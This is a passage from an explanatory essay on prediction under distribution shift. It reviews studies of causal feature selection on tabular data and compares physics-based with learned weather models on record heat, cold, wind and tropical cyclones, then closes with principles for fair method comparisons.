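The theory behind causal prediction requires a model to include all the direct causes of the outcome, so a cautious designer who keeps only the causes they are certain of breaks that condition. Nastl and Hardt say their results don't contradict the theory, but that its assumptions are unlikely to hold for data like these. They also point to possible exceptions in other work, including predicting deaths from pneumonia and hospital deaths after a change of clinical information system.

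### Were the chosen causes stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that many of the features classed as causal were unstable. They looked at the income, public health insurance and voting tasks, three in which causal features had done especially badly. Nastl and Hardt's appendix plots how much each feature's relation to the outcome changes between domains. Some of the largest changes were in features classed as causal, such as place of birth and race for income, and age for health insurance. Many non-causal features barely changed.

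Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or hidden variables affected both the features and the outcome. A true cause can also look unstable when considered on its own, because its relation to the outcome can change when another cause becomes more common. In all three cases, the selected features lacked the stability the theory assumes, and nobody had checked for it before using them.

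To show when causal features would win, they simulated an outcome

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal ones and the noise has variance 1. They trained linear regressions with s = 1. The regression on all features did better when s stayed at 1, and the regression on x alone did better when s changed to −1.

If r is independent of x and b·r has variance 1, regression on all features has an error of 1 + (1 − s)², while regression on x alone has an error of 1 + s². With s = 1 the errors are 1 and 2, and with s = −1 they are 5 and 2. They are equal at s = ½, so ignoring the unstable relation is better only once it has lost more than half its strength. This may be why using all features works better under moderate shifts between real domains.

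The simulation supports selecting stable features more than selecting causes. In its equation, r helps determine y, so r acts like a cause whose effect changes sign. A designer who kept every variable in the equation for y would have kept r and done worse.

Nastl and Hardt's study is good evidence that selecting features the research literature identifies as causes doesn't improve predictions on common tabular datasets. The reply gives a plausible reason, but no real dataset on which causal selection predicts better. Its proposed remedy is also hard to apply, because measuring how a relation changes in the test domain requires labels from that domain.

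### Physics against learned weather models

The structural priors used in weather forecasting are much better tested. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and forecasters check the results against observations every day. HRES, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, is the leading single forecast of this kind. Its learned competitors are neural networks trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model.

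In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. They defined a record as a value beyond anything in the ERA5 data for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land, counting each grid point and time separately.

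The learned models' weights stayed fixed throughout the test year, so the comparison tests how well the models extrapolate from their training data, not how well they adapt.

Across all forecasts for 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, except Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking weather alone, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in forecasts for the next few days. The learned models underestimated both the heat in heat records and the cold in cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft cap on their predictions near the most extreme values in the training data. The results for 2018 were similar.

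### Why a good average forecast misses records

A model trained to minimise squared error will underpredict extremes even if it extrapolates well. In a simple example, the difference between the temperature and its local average has mean 0 and variance 9, and a physical forecast equals the true difference plus an independent error with mean 0 and variance 3. If the difference and the error are both normally distributed, the forecast with the lowest mean squared error multiplies the physical one by 9/(9 + 3), or 0.75, which reduces the mean squared error from 3 to 2.25.

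When the true difference is 8°C, the physical forecast is right on average, but the other forecast averages 6°C, which is 2°C too low. The other forecast's mean squared error is then 2² + 0.75² × 3, or about 5.7, compared with 3 for the physical forecast. When the true difference is 12°C, the other forecast is 3°C too low on average. Its bias grows in proportion to the true difference, much as in the weather data, even though it uses the available information perfectly.

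Selecting only the days when a record occurred also hides false alarms. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Zhongwei Zhang was also the lead author of the earlier comparison.) They tested HRES and three learned models on the same forecasts for 2022, using the same observations for all four. The table converts their rates for heat records into counts per 100 records that occurred.

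| Model | Records forecast | Correct | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 152 | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught about 26 more records than Aurora but raised about 88 more false alarms. If we count only these two kinds of mistake, HRES is better for anyone who considers a missed record more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

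HRES generally had the lowest squared error on days when records occurred. On a second score, which also counts false alarms and can penalise them three times as heavily as misses, it did considerably worse than all the learned models at longer lead times. HRES had no consistent advantage on a third score, which is computed after recalibrating every model to remove systematic overprediction and underprediction. Biegert and colleagues conclude that the models contain roughly the same information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather has the least. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also recalibrates the forecasts, and finds that GraphCast and Fuxi are the most informative in most settings, including for records.

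This doesn't fully explain the original result, because Zhang and colleagues also compared precision and recall over a range of warning thresholds. That comparison does count false alarms, and HRES still did better. However, they scored the ERA5-trained models and HRES against different reconstructions of the weather.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

Weather services usually run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together describe the range of possible weather. An ensemble can show a 20% chance of a record even if its average forecast falls well short of the record. Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble with records, because these ensembles are trained on the same historical data.

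*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tests this for heat in 2022. It compares two learned ensembles, GenCast and FGN, with the European Centre's physical ensemble, both with and without a simple statistical correction. The correction adjusts the physical ensemble's mean and spread at each location and was fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The Brier score in the table is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 or 0.

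| Measure for heat records | Physics, raw | Physics, corrected | GenCast | FGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over raw physics, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Error of the ensemble average on records | 2.8–4.1°C | 1.4–2.9°C | 1.4–2.9°C | 1.4–2.9°C |

The ranges cover forecasts from half a day to five days ahead, and the last row gives a single range for the corrected physical ensemble and both learned ones. The correction closed most of the gap in missed records, which suggests many of the raw ensemble's misses came from local biases and too narrow a spread. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and its probabilities were still less accurate than those of the learned models.

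These results depend strongly on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European Centre's operational estimate of the weather, which contained 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. When they used ERA5 instead, the learned ensembles lost much of their advantage, and the physical ensemble had better Brier scores for records at midnight UTC. They therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. FGN improved the Brier score for records at the stations by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%.

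These results cover one year and one variable. Wessel and colleagues show that the learned ensembles forecast record heat at least as well as the physical one, but they don't rule out limits on how well the learned ensembles extrapolate.

### Removing the strongest storms from training

Weather that breaks a local record may still be familiar to a global model. A temperature that would be a record for London in July is ordinary on a summer afternoon in Seville. To test extrapolation more directly, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025, *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*) removed the strongest storms in all regions from the training data of FourCastNet, a learned weather model.

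Because stronger storms have lower central pressure, the researchers deleted every moment between 1979 and 2015 when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed storms of roughly Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data. They trained a control model on the same amount of data but kept all the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights, then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals in ERA5.

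The model trained without strong storms barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. When it started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Its accuracy on ordinary weather was similar to that of the other models, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the failure. The control model did about as well as one trained on all the data, so the smaller dataset did not cause the failure.

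The reduced training data still included very low-pressure storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help, probably because different physical processes drive them. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin. In the western Pacific, it matched the model trained on all the data on 3 of 13 storms. The model could transfer what it had learned to a new location if the training data included storms with similar physics elsewhere.

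A physical model applies the same equations to weak and strong storms, so deleting strong storms from an archive should affect it much less than a network trained on that archive. But adding one physical law to a network may not give it the same advantage. Winds in a real cyclone nearly satisfy a balance between pressure and rotation. FourCastNet violated this balance near the storm's centre even when it had trained on strong storms and forecast their pressures fairly well. Sun and colleagues therefore doubt that enforcing the balance would enable the network to forecast strong storms after training without them. They tested only FourCastNet, an older model, but expect the result to apply to others that learn in the same way.

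### Storm paths and storm strength

Newer learned ensembles forecast a cyclone's path better than its strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested several on 178 tropical cyclones. Of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, FGN gave the storm's true position a higher probability than the European Centre's physical ensemble did in about 90% of cases, and GenCast did so in 78%. Both learned ensembles underestimated the strongest winds, while the physical ensemble's peak winds were on average within 10% of the reference.

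The training data could explain the difference. A cyclone's path depends largely on large-scale winds, which are common, while extreme winds near the centre are rare. ERA5 also underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, so models trained on it may learn the same error. FGN and the 2025 version of GenCast were trained first on ERA5 and then on more accurate operational data, but their storm strengths remained closer to those in ERA5. This suggests that the pretraining data still influenced them, although the researchers didn't isolate its effect.

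### What would make a comparison fair?

None of these studies is a completely fair test of the two approaches. Both sides should have the same information, but in the hospital task the causal models had 5 features and their competitors had 7,491. Zhang and colleagues point out that HRES was also at a disadvantage in their study. The ERA5 data used to start the learned forecasts include observations from up to nine hours after the nominal start time, while HRES uses observations from up to three hours after it.

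Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good methods look better. Suppose the accuracies of each method's settings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The best of 50 random settings is on average 2.2 points above the mean, while the best of 5 is 1.2 points above it. A researcher who tries 50 settings of a new method and 5 of an equally good baseline would therefore see an average gain of about 1 point.

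Researchers also need to count every label from the test distribution, including those they use to choose settings or check an assumption. The number of labels can change which approach does better. In the two-feature hospital example, the structural rule did better than refitting on four labels but worse than refitting on six. The weather studies didn't let the learned models update on the observations that arrive every day, so we can't tell from them how well an adaptive model would do.

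Researchers should also know the type of shift, because real domains usually differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why a method failed. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by creating the shift themselves and including a control with the same small amount of data. For tabular data, researchers could hold out a range of inputs, or change one relation in a realistic simulator, and measure each method's error as the shift grows.

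Finally, a designer should check the structural assumption before relying on it, without using the test labels. With several training domains, the designer can fit the supposedly stable relation in each one and discard the assumption if the fits clearly disagree. Only eight of the 16 tabular tasks had at least two training domains with enough data for this. Passing the check does not prove the assumption, because a relation can hold in every training domain and fail in a new one. But a structural model that fails the check has a false assumption, so its errors on new data are weak evidence of what a model with a correct assumption could achieve.
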